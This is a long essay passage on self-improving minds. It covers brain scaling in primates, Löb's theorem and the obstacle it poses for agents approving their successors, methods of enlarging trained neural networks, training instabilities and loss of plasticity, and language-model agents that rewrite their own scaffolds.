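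A primate brain with twice as many neurons weighs about twice as much. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass expected of a primate brain with its number of neurons, and the expected ratio of neurons in the cerebral cortex to neurons elsewhere. On this view, the human brain is an enlarged primate brain. The primate design still matters, because brains in other groups of mammals scale differently. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* explains that primates pack their neurons more tightly, which lets them add more without needing an impossibly large brain.

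If Herculano-Houzel is right, primate brains follow the same rules from the size of a gorilla's to the size of ours, which has about three times as many neurons. Our ancestors also probably crossed no wide gap between working designs, and at most an occasional narrow one, because every generation had to survive. Humans did gain abilities that no other ape has, such as language, but even a sudden gain would not be a gap of this kind. All of this is consistent with Lem, who placed the first zone of silence above the human brain.

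*Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* attributes the limit on the number of neurons in other great apes to energy. A gorilla needs to eat for about eight hours a day, and more neurons would require more food. Our ancestors may have escaped this limit by cooking, which makes more of the energy in food available and requires no change to the brain's design.

Critics reply that the human brain has changed in more than size. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites an old comparison in which the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of a chimpanzee's. *A Brain for Speech* says it is contentious whether the prefrontal cortex grew disproportionately. It concludes that this region grew together with other higher areas, while the areas for sensation and movement changed less.

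The total number of neurons can also be a poor guide to a brain's capacity. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, leaving only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. Marhounová and colleagues point out that capacity also depends on a brain's connections, the distances between its neurons and the speed of its signals.

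Genetic evidence suggests that the human brain evolved through many separate changes. *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* reports about 3,000 human-accelerated regions, which are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other animals but changed quickly in our lineage. Not all of them affect the brain. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* notes that researchers have found only a few human genes with large effects on the size of the cortex, and that many other changes probably have small effects.

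Even if these replies are right, evolution could have reorganised the brain through a long series of working designs between apes and humans. The replies matter more to someone who hopes to continue the process by adding neurons alone. Evolution had millions of years to adjust the rest of the brain as it grew. If the extra neurons were useful only because of those adjustments, our ancestors' success is weak evidence that adding neurons alone would work.

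## An agent that must prove its successor safe

A single mind that rewrites itself lacks the protection that selective breeding gave the guppies. But if it is a program, it can read its own code and work out what a rewrite would do. It could then refuse each rewrite until it has proved that the change serves its goal.

### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that works this way. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be a poor one, and a proof searcher. The searcher works from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's starting code, its information about its surroundings, and its utility function, a formula that scores its performance and takes computing time into account. The searcher tries out programs that write proofs until one proves that switching to some new program now has higher utility than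 carrying on as before. The machine then switches. The new program may replace any of the old software, including the proof searcher.

Schmidhuber claims that such a rewrite is globally optimal, with "no local maxima". The proof has to show that the rewrite beats carrying on as before, which includes waiting for whatever the searcher would find later. Suppose the machine has 100 days left. A rewrite available today would earn one extra point a day, and in ten days the searcher would find another that earns three extra points a day. If today's rewrite deletes the searcher, the machine waits, because switching is worth 100 points and waiting is worth 270. It switches if the rewrite leaves the searcher running, since switching is then worth 280.

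A gap between designs would not trap this machine, because it can switch to any design, however distant, once it has the proof. In the theorem, "globally optimal" means only that making a proven rewrite is better than waiting. This doesn't imply that the machine ever reaches the best design or even improves, since a machine that never finds a proof keeps its first program forever.

The machine may be unable to prove that some useful rewrites are useful, because Gödel's first theorem implies that its axioms leave some truths unprovable. Rice's theorem also rules out a general method for deciding whether what a program computes has a given nontrivial property. Schmidhuber concedes that one can construct environments in which the machine never proves any rewrite useful. He replies that theorems about infinite domains matter little to a machine that will face a limited number of events in its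 lifetime, and that humans cannot do much either if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof. But humans can do more than the second reply implies, since they adopt many improvements because they pass tests.

Time is a more practical limit. The searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs and gives shorter ones more. A program of 100 instructions, each one of two kinds, gets one part in 2¹⁰⁰ of the time. Even if the right program were that long and needed only a single step, a computer that took a billion billion steps a second would search for about 40,000 years. Schmidhuber proves that his search is as fast as possible apart from constant factors, but in this example the constant factor is about 10³⁰. Yampolskiy considers searches of this type optimal in theory but infeasible in practice.

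### What a theory can prove about itself

Another difficulty arises when an agent wants to build a successor that reasons exactly as it does, and more computing time would not remove it. This difficulty follows from two theorems about formal theories. Let T be a consistent theory that includes arithmetic and has axioms a computer could list.

Gödel's second theorem is that T cannot prove its own consistency, but it can come close. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) gives the example of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For each finite set of its axioms, ZFC can prove that the set is consistent, and it can also prove that such a proof always exists. Any contradiction would use only finitely many axioms, so ZFC could prove its own consistency if it could go from "ZFC proves this in every case" to "this is true in every case". But ZFC cannot justify that step about itself.

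Löb's theorem, from 1955, determines when a theory can justify such a step. For any statement φ, a theory T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if T can already prove φ.

The proof uses a sentence S that refers to itself: "If T proves S, then φ is true." Suppose T proves that its proofs of φ are reliable. The argument then runs:

1. If T proves S, it can also prove that it has done so. Combining this with S gives a proof of φ.
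2. T's proofs of φ are reliable, so φ is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 establish that if T proves S, then φ is true. This is S itself. T can carry out the same reasoning, so T proves S.
4. T can then prove that it proves S, and φ follows.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If T proves its own consistency, it proves that T never proves 0 = 1. T then also proves "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, T proves 0 = 1, so T is inconsistent.

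The difficulty extends beyond arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. Löb's argument assumes only that the agent draws conclusions from its beliefs, knows what it believes, and believes whatever its logic proves. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid the problem.

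### Why the agent cannot approve a copy of itself

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) asked when an agent would approve a successor with similar reasoning and goals. If each generation approves such a successor, the agents repeat like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward design fails because of a problem they call the Löbian obstacle.

Suppose an agent takes an action only if the theory T proves the action safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule, also using T.

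1. The agent cannot check the successor's actions one by one in advance. As Fallenstein and Soares (2015) put it in *Vingean Reflection*, an agent that could predict a smarter successor in detail would already be as smart.
2. It therefore has to rely on the successor's rule, which is to do only what T proves safe.
3. To conclude that the successor is safe, it must prove in T that, for every action, if T proves the action safe, then the action is safe.
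4. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this about an action only if it can already prove that action safe. To prove it about every action, T would have to prove every action safe, including wiping the agent's memory.

Unless the agent's theory approves everything, which would make it useless as a guide, it cannot approve the successor, even if the successor is safe or is an exact copy of the agent. A forum reply, *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification*, stresses that this differs from the complaint that some safe rewrites cannot be proved safe. An agent could do well while missing a few good rewrites, but the Löbian obstacle rules out the most ordinary kind of rewrite.

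This problem seems to affect the Gödel machine too. Schmidhuber suggests that the machine may easily prove that doubling the speed of part of its proof searcher is worthwhile. But a faster searcher is useful only if the rewrites it finds are good, and the machine would have to prove this from the same axioms that the searcher uses.

An agent can, however, approve a successor that relies on a weaker theory. Let T₀ consist of arithmetic and some facts about the world. T₁ adds the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on up to T₁₀. An agent that uses T₁₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉, because T₁₀ includes the assumption that whatever T₉ proves is true. That successor can approve one that uses T₈. The tenth successor uses T₀. It can still act, but it can't approve another successor in this way because the sequence has no weaker theory.

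Each new agent may be faster and better at finding proofs than its maker, but it has to accept fewer assumptions. Starting at a higher level allows more rewrites. A single rule can generate the axioms for every level, so an agent that starts a billion levels up needs little more than a counter that drops by one at each rewrite. An agent could even start with a theory that contains all the numbered levels and choose any level for its first successor, but the countdown would begin from that level. The approvable rewrites always run out eventually, though they can last longer than any agent will need.

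### Ways around the obstacle

The countdown works, but it is an odd form of trust, because the agent makes its successor give up a theory that the agent has no reason to doubt. Most research on the problem has looked for a way to trust a successor whose theory is as strong as the agent's own. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit where Fallenstein and Soares worked.

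Reasoning about a smarter successor is called Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. The article *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with a chess player deciding whether to think for another minute. The player cannot predict its exact thoughts, but it would not bother thinking if it expected those thoughts to aim at losing. Similarly, an agent should trust its successor's way of thinking without knowing the result, but the example does not show how to achieve this. In 2015, Fallenstein and Soares considered formal proof the best available model of such trust, but they doubted that real agents would ever base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

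One approach is to let the successor think but not act. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), this turns the problem into an easier one about trust, and a self-modifying machine might achieve it by restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. For example, it could keep a small proof checker fixed and freely rewrite the program that finds proofs. The checker inspects each proof before the machine acts on it, so the machine never has to trust an unchecked proof. But every action must wait for the checker, and the checker and its axioms can never improve.

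Too much trust in a successor causes a different problem. Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day, and may wait if it can prove that a later version of itself will press it. If each version can rely completely on the proofs of the next, each can prove that waiting is safe, and none of them ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, call this the procrastination paradox. A solution to the Löbian obstacle must let an agent trust its successor without letting it put off a task forever.

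Replacing proof with high probability looks promising but still runs into problems. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities without contradicting itself. But Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox returns in almost the same form, and no real computer could run the system.

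*Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers a program that estimates quantities from arguments and revises its estimates when it sees new arguments. If the program trusts itself, learning that a good argument for a high estimate exists should raise its estimate even before it sees the argument. The paper considers such self-trust plausible because Löb's theorem does not seem to apply, but it offers no proof.

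Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Philosophers often defend the rules of probability by showing that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Avoiding every such set of bets is too strict a standard for mathematics, because a bookmaker who knew every consequence of your beliefs could always exploit you. Logical induction requires only that such bets be hard to find. Demski and colleagues write that it has useful properties for reasoning about oneself. However, its early beliefs can be almost anything. It also assigns probabilities to only finitely many statements at any time, and a statement listing all its current beliefs would be much longer than any of those statements. No one has yet used it to prove a satisfactory theorem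 about agents that trust their successors.

The 2025 paper proves some results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, though it presents them as sketches. In the simplest result, an agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation. It then has no reason to rewrite itself, provided that its rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. This is unsurprising, because no decisions remain for a later version to make.

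In the most realistic result, the agent decides one situation at a time and does not know its later choices. Such an agent can choose badly even if it never rewrites itself. Suppose it chooses red or green twice and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. Two greens pay $10, two reds pay $5, and a mixed pair pays nothing. If the agent thinks its other choice is more than two-thirds likely to be red, it does better by choosing red. Two reds are a local optimum, since changing one choice loses $5 but changing both gains $5. An agent in this position might want to rewrite itself so that it makes both choices together.

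The theorem assumes there are no such traps. It also assumes that each rewrite changes the agent's response to exactly one situation and cannot force further rewrites. A stronger assumption is that the agent knows how good its best later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and say it almost violates the principle that a successor is unpredictable. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an undated paper on a personal website, claims to replace this assumption with a condition that the agent can check for itself, provided it settles for less than the global optimum.

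Even without these restrictions, the theorem would concern stability more than growth. It shows when an agent has no reason to change how it makes decisions, but a self-improving agent needs to know when a change is good. Demski and colleagues expect some limits to remain for agents that learn from experience, because no agent can observe all the consequences of a permanent change to itself in finite time.

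### Lem's comparison with Gödel

Golem compared a mind's ignorance of the zone ahead to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But incompleteness doesn't stop anyone from reaching the truths that a theory can't prove. Goodstein's theorem, for instance, states that certain sequences of whole numbers, which grow enormously at first, always come back down to zero. The usual axioms of arithmetic cannot prove it, but those of set theory can. Similarly, an agent that uses T₀ can adopt T₁ by accepting a new axiom. Gödel's theorem only limits how certain the agent can be about this step, because the agent can't prove beforehand, in T₀, that the new axiom is true.

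Theories also don't form separate levels like Lem's, and nothing in the mathematics corresponds to a zone of silence. An agent that adds an axiom can still prove everything it could before. Logicians have also shown that if adding an axiom makes such a theory stronger, some other axiom would make it stronger by less, so there is no smallest step.

But Golem is right that a mind may be unable to tell a good step from a bad one. A consistent theory T cannot prove its own consistency, so it also cannot rule out the false axiom "T is inconsistent". An agent that reasons with T could add this axiom and never reach a contradiction. It would then believe that T proves everything, because an inconsistent theory does. If it was willing to do whatever it believed T could prove safe, it would be willing to do anything.

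But the agent also has evidence from mathematicians, who have used arithmetic for centuries without finding a contradiction. That is a good reason to prefer the true axiom, though not a proof. Golem also claimed that no general theory could predict what lies ahead for every mind below a zone. Rice's theorem gives some support to a claim of that form, since no single method can judge every program. But a particular mind may still be able to judge its own next step.

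### A billion verified upgrades

Yudkowsky relied on this distinction to defend his 2009 claim about a billion upgrades, each guaranteed correct. A reader objected that no intelligent system can know how it would react to everything, citing Gödel's theorem and the halting theorem (no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop). Yudkowsky replied that we know 2 + 3 = 5 even though no method can determine, for every program, whether it outputs 5. Designers can choose code they understand, so they don't have to verify arbitrary code.

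The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, is a good answer to the objection from undecidability. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the kernel does what its specification requires, partly because they had designed it with the proof in mind.

Yudkowsky's reply was incomplete. His own work with Herreshoff showed four years later that Löb's theorem is a problem even for code that the agent understands perfectly. His claim can survive this, because an agent could start a billion levels up or keep its proof checker fixed. But the guarantee would cover less than he suggested because, as the reader pointed out, a new component can work exactly as intended and still fail to improve the whole system in an unpredictable world.

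Bukatin (2024), in *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, lists other ways a proof can mislead. Its description of the world may be wrong, the people running the verification may make mistakes, or the proof-checking software may have a bug. One of his examples is the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Engineers had reasoned that a number in its guidance software could not grow too large, which was true of the older Ariane 4. The new rocket flew a different path, so the number overflowed and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch. Bukatin thinks researchers gave the Löbian obstacle too much attention, because it is only one of many reasons proofs fall short of certainty, and agents will need tests anyway.

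Defenders of the research answer that a mind that changes itself a billion times must be more confident in each change than ordinary reasoning allows. If each upgrade has an independent one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal flaw, the mind has only a 37% chance of getting through them all. For a 99% chance, the risk per upgrade must be about one in a hundred billion. It is hard to see how tests alone could establish a risk that low. Proofs can't establish it either if they share a doubtful assumption. For example, if there is a 1% chance that the specification leaves out something vital, a billion flawless proofs don't reduce that chance.

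The Löbian obstacle affects only agents that refuse to act without proof. An agent that accepts less can build a good successor, though it risks building a bad one. Even an agent that requires proof has a working design available, since a successor with the same theory would work as well as its maker. The agent knows how to build this successor but declines to, which Chalmers would call a motivational defeater. The barrier is therefore purely one of verification, not a lack of working designs. It doesn't apply to natural selection, or to the AI agents that now rewrite their own programs, which test their changes instead of proving them safe.

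## Enlarging a trained neural network

Engineers enlarge an artificial neural network by adding neurons or layers, measuring how well the larger network works, and going back to the old one if the results are worse than they hoped. They rarely prove anything about the larger network. They can test it at every stage of its growth, which nobody can do with a brain. This makes neural networks a good place to look for gaps between working designs.

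A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units, which loosely resemble neurons. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and uses the sum to compute the number it passes on, called its activation. The weights make up most of the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are. For a language model, the loss is high if the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. To train the network, developers run it on examples and repeatedly adjust every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

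### Enlargement without a gap

*Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) showed how to enlarge a trained network without changing what it does. Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 12 to the next layer. A second unit with the same incoming weights will also have an activation of 3, and will match the first unit on every other input too. If both units are then given an outgoing weight of 2, together they contribute 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 12, and the rest of the network receives the same input as before.

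An engineer can also add a layer that passes on its input unchanged. This works with a common type of unit that turns negative numbers into zero, because doing so twice has the same effect as doing it once. It does not work with some other types of unit.

Exact copies usually receive the same adjustments in training, so they would stay identical and the extra capacity would go to waste. Engineers therefore add a little random noise to the copies. Chen and colleagues report that the noise causes a brief dip in performance, smaller than the dips earlier growth methods caused.

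They tested the method on a network that recognises objects in photographs. They first trained a narrow version, with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, and then widened it to the standard size. The widened network reached its final accuracy after about 3 million training steps, not counting those used to train the narrow version. A network of the same size that started from random weights took about 5 million steps to reach the same accuracy. The widened network would have stopped at a lower accuracy if the narrow network's solution had trapped it.

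*When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) still uses the method as its main baseline for widening language models. Other researchers now enlarge a network many times during a single training run. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) describes a procedure that inserts copies of four middle layers at each stage, then resumes training, so a model that starts with four layers reaches 32 after seven enlargements. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares models that grew in depth with models that had all their layers throughout. Growth reduced training computation by an estimated 22% to 26%. The grown models also made better use of examples in their input and solved more school mathematics problems when given a few worked examples.

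### When the layers do not fit

Some ways of adding layers temporarily make a network worse. In *SOLAR 10.7B*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) took two copies of a 32-layer language model, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and joined them into a 48-layer model. At the join, layer 9 of the second copy received the output of layer 24 of the first, though it had been trained on the output of layer 8. The joined model initially performed worse than the original, but it recovered quickly with further training and ended with an average benchmark score of 66.0, compared with 61.0 for the original.

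Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LESA*, measured how far performance falls when engineers join layers in roughly this way. Their measure was perplexity, for which lower is better. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is as uncertain about the next word as if five words were equally likely. They also tried a gentler method, in which they trained a small network to predict a layer's weights from those of the layers on either side, then used it to generate new layers to go in between. In each case, they increased the number of layers by half and measured the result before any further training:

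| Model (billions of parameters) | Original perplexity | After joining two copies | After inserting predicted layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8) | 5.20 | 7.81 | 6.35 |
| Llama 3 (70) | 1.98 | 4.21 | 2.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5) | 9.30 | 11.75 | 10.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 6.03 | 7.99 | 7.04 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32) | 3.78 | Infinite | 5.67 |
| Mistral Small (24) | 4.43 | 6.51 | 5.17 |

These figures give some support to the idea that gaps get worse at higher levels. Joining two copies raised perplexity by 50% in the smaller Llama model and by 113% in the larger one. In the three Qwen models, from smallest to largest, the increase was 26%, 33% and infinite. The predicted layers did less damage, but it still grew with model size within each family. However, the pattern comes from only five models, and the infinite value may be partly a numerical failure.

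Recovery can be slow. Yang and colleagues trained the enlarged 8-billion-parameter model further on about 1.5 billion words and word fragments. The version made by joining two copies averaged 48 on their benchmarks after 76 hours on eight graphics processors, while the version with predicted layers averaged 64 after 46 hours. But Meta trained the original model on about ten thousand times as much text, so the joined version might have recovered with more training.

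Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, found a much smaller fall when they placed each copied layer directly after its original. They doubled a 17-billion-parameter model from 28 layers to 56, and its average benchmark score fell from 58.6 to 58.0. The score then rose to 59.1 after 1,000 more training steps, less than 2% of the original's 60,000. Doubling the layers of a 3-billion-parameter model in the same way lowered its score by up to 1.9 points, so the damage does not always grow with size.

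They later doubled the number of experts in the enlarged model. Experts are subnetworks, and the model uses only a few of them for each word. This time the score hardly changed, going from 61.96 to 61.94, and further training raised it to 64.2. In smaller models, the two kinds of enlargement worked equally well in either order. The two evidently do not clash, whereas the mouse experiments left open whether several enhancements would.

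A small difference in design can decide whether there is a serious gap. In most modern language models, each layer adds its output to a running total. The original 2017 design also rescaled this total after every addition. When Wang and colleagues doubled the layers of a small model of the older type, its score fell from 37.4 to 29.1, which is about what guessing would achieve. The fall was larger in models that had trained for longer, at 2 points after 8,000 steps, 5 after 16,000 and 8 after 24,000. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to Lem's zones of silence. But adding experts to the same model lowered its score by only 0.1 points, so it could still be enlarged by another method.

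Engineers can also add layers to a modern network without any drop in performance. If a new layer's output weights are all zero, it adds nothing to the running total until training changes them. *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (Cao, Wang and Aletras, 2025) combines this method with a step that matches the units in neighbouring layers before averaging them. Without this step, averaging can blend units that do different jobs, because the units in the two layers are not in the same order. The enlarged models perform better overall than those made by earlier methods.

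A network that grows smoothly might still end up worse than one that had its full size from the start. Wang and colleagues tested this by giving both the same total computing. The grown models did about as well or slightly better, unless they were enlarged so late that too little computing remained for further training. *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling* (2025) is less encouraging, reporting diminishing returns from reusing overtrained models.

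These methods only add capacity, which the network must then be trained to use. The larger networks also keep the general design of the smaller ones, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether a network could grow into a different kind of mind.

### Paths between separately trained networks

Two networks of the same size trained from different random starting weights usually end up with very different weights but similar accuracy. Each seems to sit at the bottom of its own valley in the loss. (Low loss is good, so a valley here corresponds to a peak in the NK model.) If high loss surrounded every valley, a network could not change gradually into another good one without getting worse on the way.

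*Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (2018) reports that the low-loss valleys are connected, a property called mode connectivity. Networks on the straight line between two trained networks usually make many errors. But when the researchers let the path bend at one point and trained that point to lower the loss along the whole path, accuracy stayed high all the way. *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) extends the test to pairs of networks trained with different methods and settings. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), networks along such a path give different answers on new examples, so they are not the same network in another form.

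The straight line fails partly because the order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one network's first unit responds to vertical edges and its second to horizontal edges, while another network has them the other way round. The networks do the same thing, but averaging their weights produces two identical units, each half vertical and half horizontal. *Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (2020) describes a method that matches up the units before searching for a better path. In 2022, Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues found that, after such matching, loss barely rose even along the straight line between some separately trained image networks.

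Matching does not always work. Ainsworth and colleagues removed the rise only in very wide networks. Other researchers found rises between language models that had learned different strategies for the same task, such as looking only at which words occur or also at their order. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) introduces a measure of how well a landscape's solutions connect, and small networks can score badly on it. *Loss Patterns of Neural Networks* (2019) describes a mathematical proof of connectedness as needing only very mild assumptions, but the proof covers networks with far more parameters than they need to fit their data.

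These paths would be of limited help to a self-improving mind. A researcher must already have the networks at both ends to find a path, so the method cannot lead to a better design that nobody has found. The networks along a path are also about equally good, like the designs along ridges in abstract landscapes. But the paths do cast doubt on the idea that working designs are isolated, with nothing usable between them.

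### Sudden failures during training

Training a large network can go wrong even when nobody changes its design. The loss may fall for weeks and then jump within a few steps. Google's engineers saw about 20 such spikes in 2022 while training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters. Each time, they returned to a copy of the model saved about 100 steps earlier and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. The same batches caused no spike when the engineers started from a different saved copy, so the text alone was not the cause.

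The smaller versions of PaLM had no spikes. As in May's model, a system that was stable when small became unstable when large, with little warning. But in 2023, Google researchers produced two known kinds of instability in small networks by making larger adjustments at each training step. The remedies used in large networks also worked in these small ones. Engineers can therefore study some of a large network's dangers cheaply before building it.

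One of these instabilities involves attention scores, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier word. The scores can grow until training breaks down. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, using a method that shrinks the relevant weights whenever the scores pass a limit. The company reported no loss spikes at all. (Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each word, so it is not simply a larger PaLM.)

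New designs can bring new instabilities. At the end of 2025, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek described a design in which several running totals pass through the network and mix at every layer. When they trained a 27-billion-parameter model with this design, its loss suddenly rose, and they found that repeated mixing could amplify signals about 3,000 times. Even modest amplification at each step can have this effect. A signal that grows by 14% at each of 60 steps ends up about 2,600 times as large. The researchers then required each new total to be a weighted average of the old ones, which kept the amplification to about 1.6 times. This removed the instability while keeping the design, but they could do it only because they had worked out the cause.

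### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Shibhansh Dohare and his colleagues demonstrated this in *Nature* in 2024, after describing the main experiment in a 2023 preprint, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained a network on thousands of tasks, one after another. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs. It got 89% right on an early task but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a much simpler network that can only add up weighted inputs.

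This was partly because many units had become inactive. If a unit's activation is zero for every input, training no longer adjusts its incoming weights, so it usually stays inactive. Other weights had become very large, and the remaining units had become too similar to one another.

Loss of plasticity also affects networks that learn by trial and error. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports it in two well-known game-playing systems and finds that a different type of unit reduces it. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) reports that networks whose units only add up weighted inputs keep their plasticity however many layers they have. But these networks can represent only simple relationships. Representing complex ones requires units that do more than add up weighted inputs, which puts plasticity at risk.

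Of all the evidence from neural networks, this comes closest to a mind that still works but can no longer improve. It is not a full barrier, because a fresh network of the same design can learn the task that the old one cannot. Dohare and colleagues also kept a network learning without complete retraining, by continually resetting a small number of its least useful units to random weights while the rest went on working.

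Researchers are still working out the causes. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper, cites a 2025 explanation called spectral collapse. On this account, the loss becomes almost flat in most directions when a new task begins, so small changes to the weights barely affect it, which gives training little guidance.

In 2025, researchers found a related problem in language models. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, a billion-parameter model, one trained on 2.3 trillion words and word fragments and the other on 3 trillion. After further training to follow instructions, the version trained on more text did over 2% worse on several benchmarks. The researchers concluded that longer training had made the model more sensitive to later changes in its weights. Yudkowsky similarly predicted that each change to a brain would leave less tolerance for the next.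 But the loss in OLMo-1B was small, and more capacity or a different training method might reduce it.

### Smooth improvement, jumps and dips

The loss of language models falls smoothly as they get larger. In a 2020 study, doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, given enough text to train on. Particular abilities can appear much more suddenly. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters solved fewer than 10% of three-digit additions, while the version with 175 billion solved 80%. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called abilities emergent if they are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and listed dozens of examples.

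Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a model has to produce a five-digit number and gets each digit right independently with the same probability. If that probability rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the chance of getting the whole number right rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Steady improvement looks like a jump if only a perfect answer counts. Schaeffer and his colleagues found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

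Defenders of emergence can answer that a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so the sudden gain in useful answers is real. Some jumps also survive a change of scoring. A 2024 study found that models stayed at the level of guessing on several benchmarks until their loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring methods that gave partial credit. A 2025 study suggests why there is evidence for both sides. In it, researchers trained the same small models many times from different random starts. On some tasks, the models mostly either learned the skill or failed. The chance of success rose smoothly with model size, but any single series of models could show a jump.

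Even real jumps in ability are poor evidence of a barrier, because the larger network still performs better. To find a barrier, we would have to look for abilities that fall as networks grow and then recover.

Larger language models do worse on a few tasks. In 2022, researchers ran a contest to find such tasks and selected 11. When a Google team tested still larger models, performance began to rise again on six of them. One possible explanation is that medium-sized models can detect a misleading clue but can't yet disregard it. The models improved in most other respects as they grew, so the declines were limited to particular skills.

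Double descent is a more general dip in performance, in which a network's errors on new examples can fall, rise and then fall again as it grows. The errors peak when the network has just enough parameters to fit its training examples exactly. Similarly, a curve with ten adjustable numbers can usually pass through ten slightly inaccurate measurements in only one way, and it may swing wildly between them. With more adjustable numbers, many curves fit, and training tends to find a smoother one. This is a true gap in size, since both smaller and larger networks work better than those near the peak. But engineers can greatly reduce the peak by penalising large weights, or skip the bad sizes by training a larger network from the start.

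## AI agents that rewrite their own program

People choose how to enlarge a neural network, but since 2023 researchers have also built AI agents that choose changes to themselves. Such an agent combines a language model, whose weights stay fixed, with an ordinary program called a scaffold. The scaffold controls the prompts sent to the model, the tools the model can use and what happens to its answers. For example, it might prompt the model for five solutions to a problem, run each one and return the best.

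Language models can write code, so the agent can also modify its own scaffold. It writes a changed version and runs it on a set of test problems, and the system keeps or discards the change based on the results. Because these agents rely on test scores instead of proofs, they can make mistakes. Their records therefore show how often a change breaks a working design, and whether the search had to pass through worse designs to reach better ones.

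### A program that improves programs

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a short program they call an improver. It takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also code, so they ran it on itself. They scored each new improver by having it improve the code for a test task and measuring how well the resulting code worked. The new improver then produced the next one in the same way.

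The main test task uses strings of ten bits. Each string's label shows whether the number of 1s in the same few hidden positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. The code must work out the rule from examples and label new strings. With GPT-4, the average accuracy over five runs started at about 61% and rose as the improver rewrote itself. One of the rewritten improvers also helped with five tasks it had not been developed on. Its solutions to a standard type of logic puzzle scored 75%, compared with 21% for the original improver's. The gain was much smaller on a problem about assigning facilities to locations, where the score rose from 20.6% to 22.1%.

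With two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, average accuracy fell from round to round. Only 12% of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 gained at least 3%. Yet GPT-3.5 had started at 65% accuracy, ahead of GPT-4, mainly because GPT-4 tended to write elaborate solutions that ran out of time.

GPT-3.5 sometimes proposed methods, such as replacing random pieces of text, that did little harm to the short task code but ruined the improver's longer code. If a method has a 2% chance of damaging each line, a ten-line program has an 82% chance of surviving intact, but a sixty-line program has only a 30% chance. In other runs, most changes did harm, so an improver that returned its input unchanged could get the best score. The system stopped improving once it selected such an improver.

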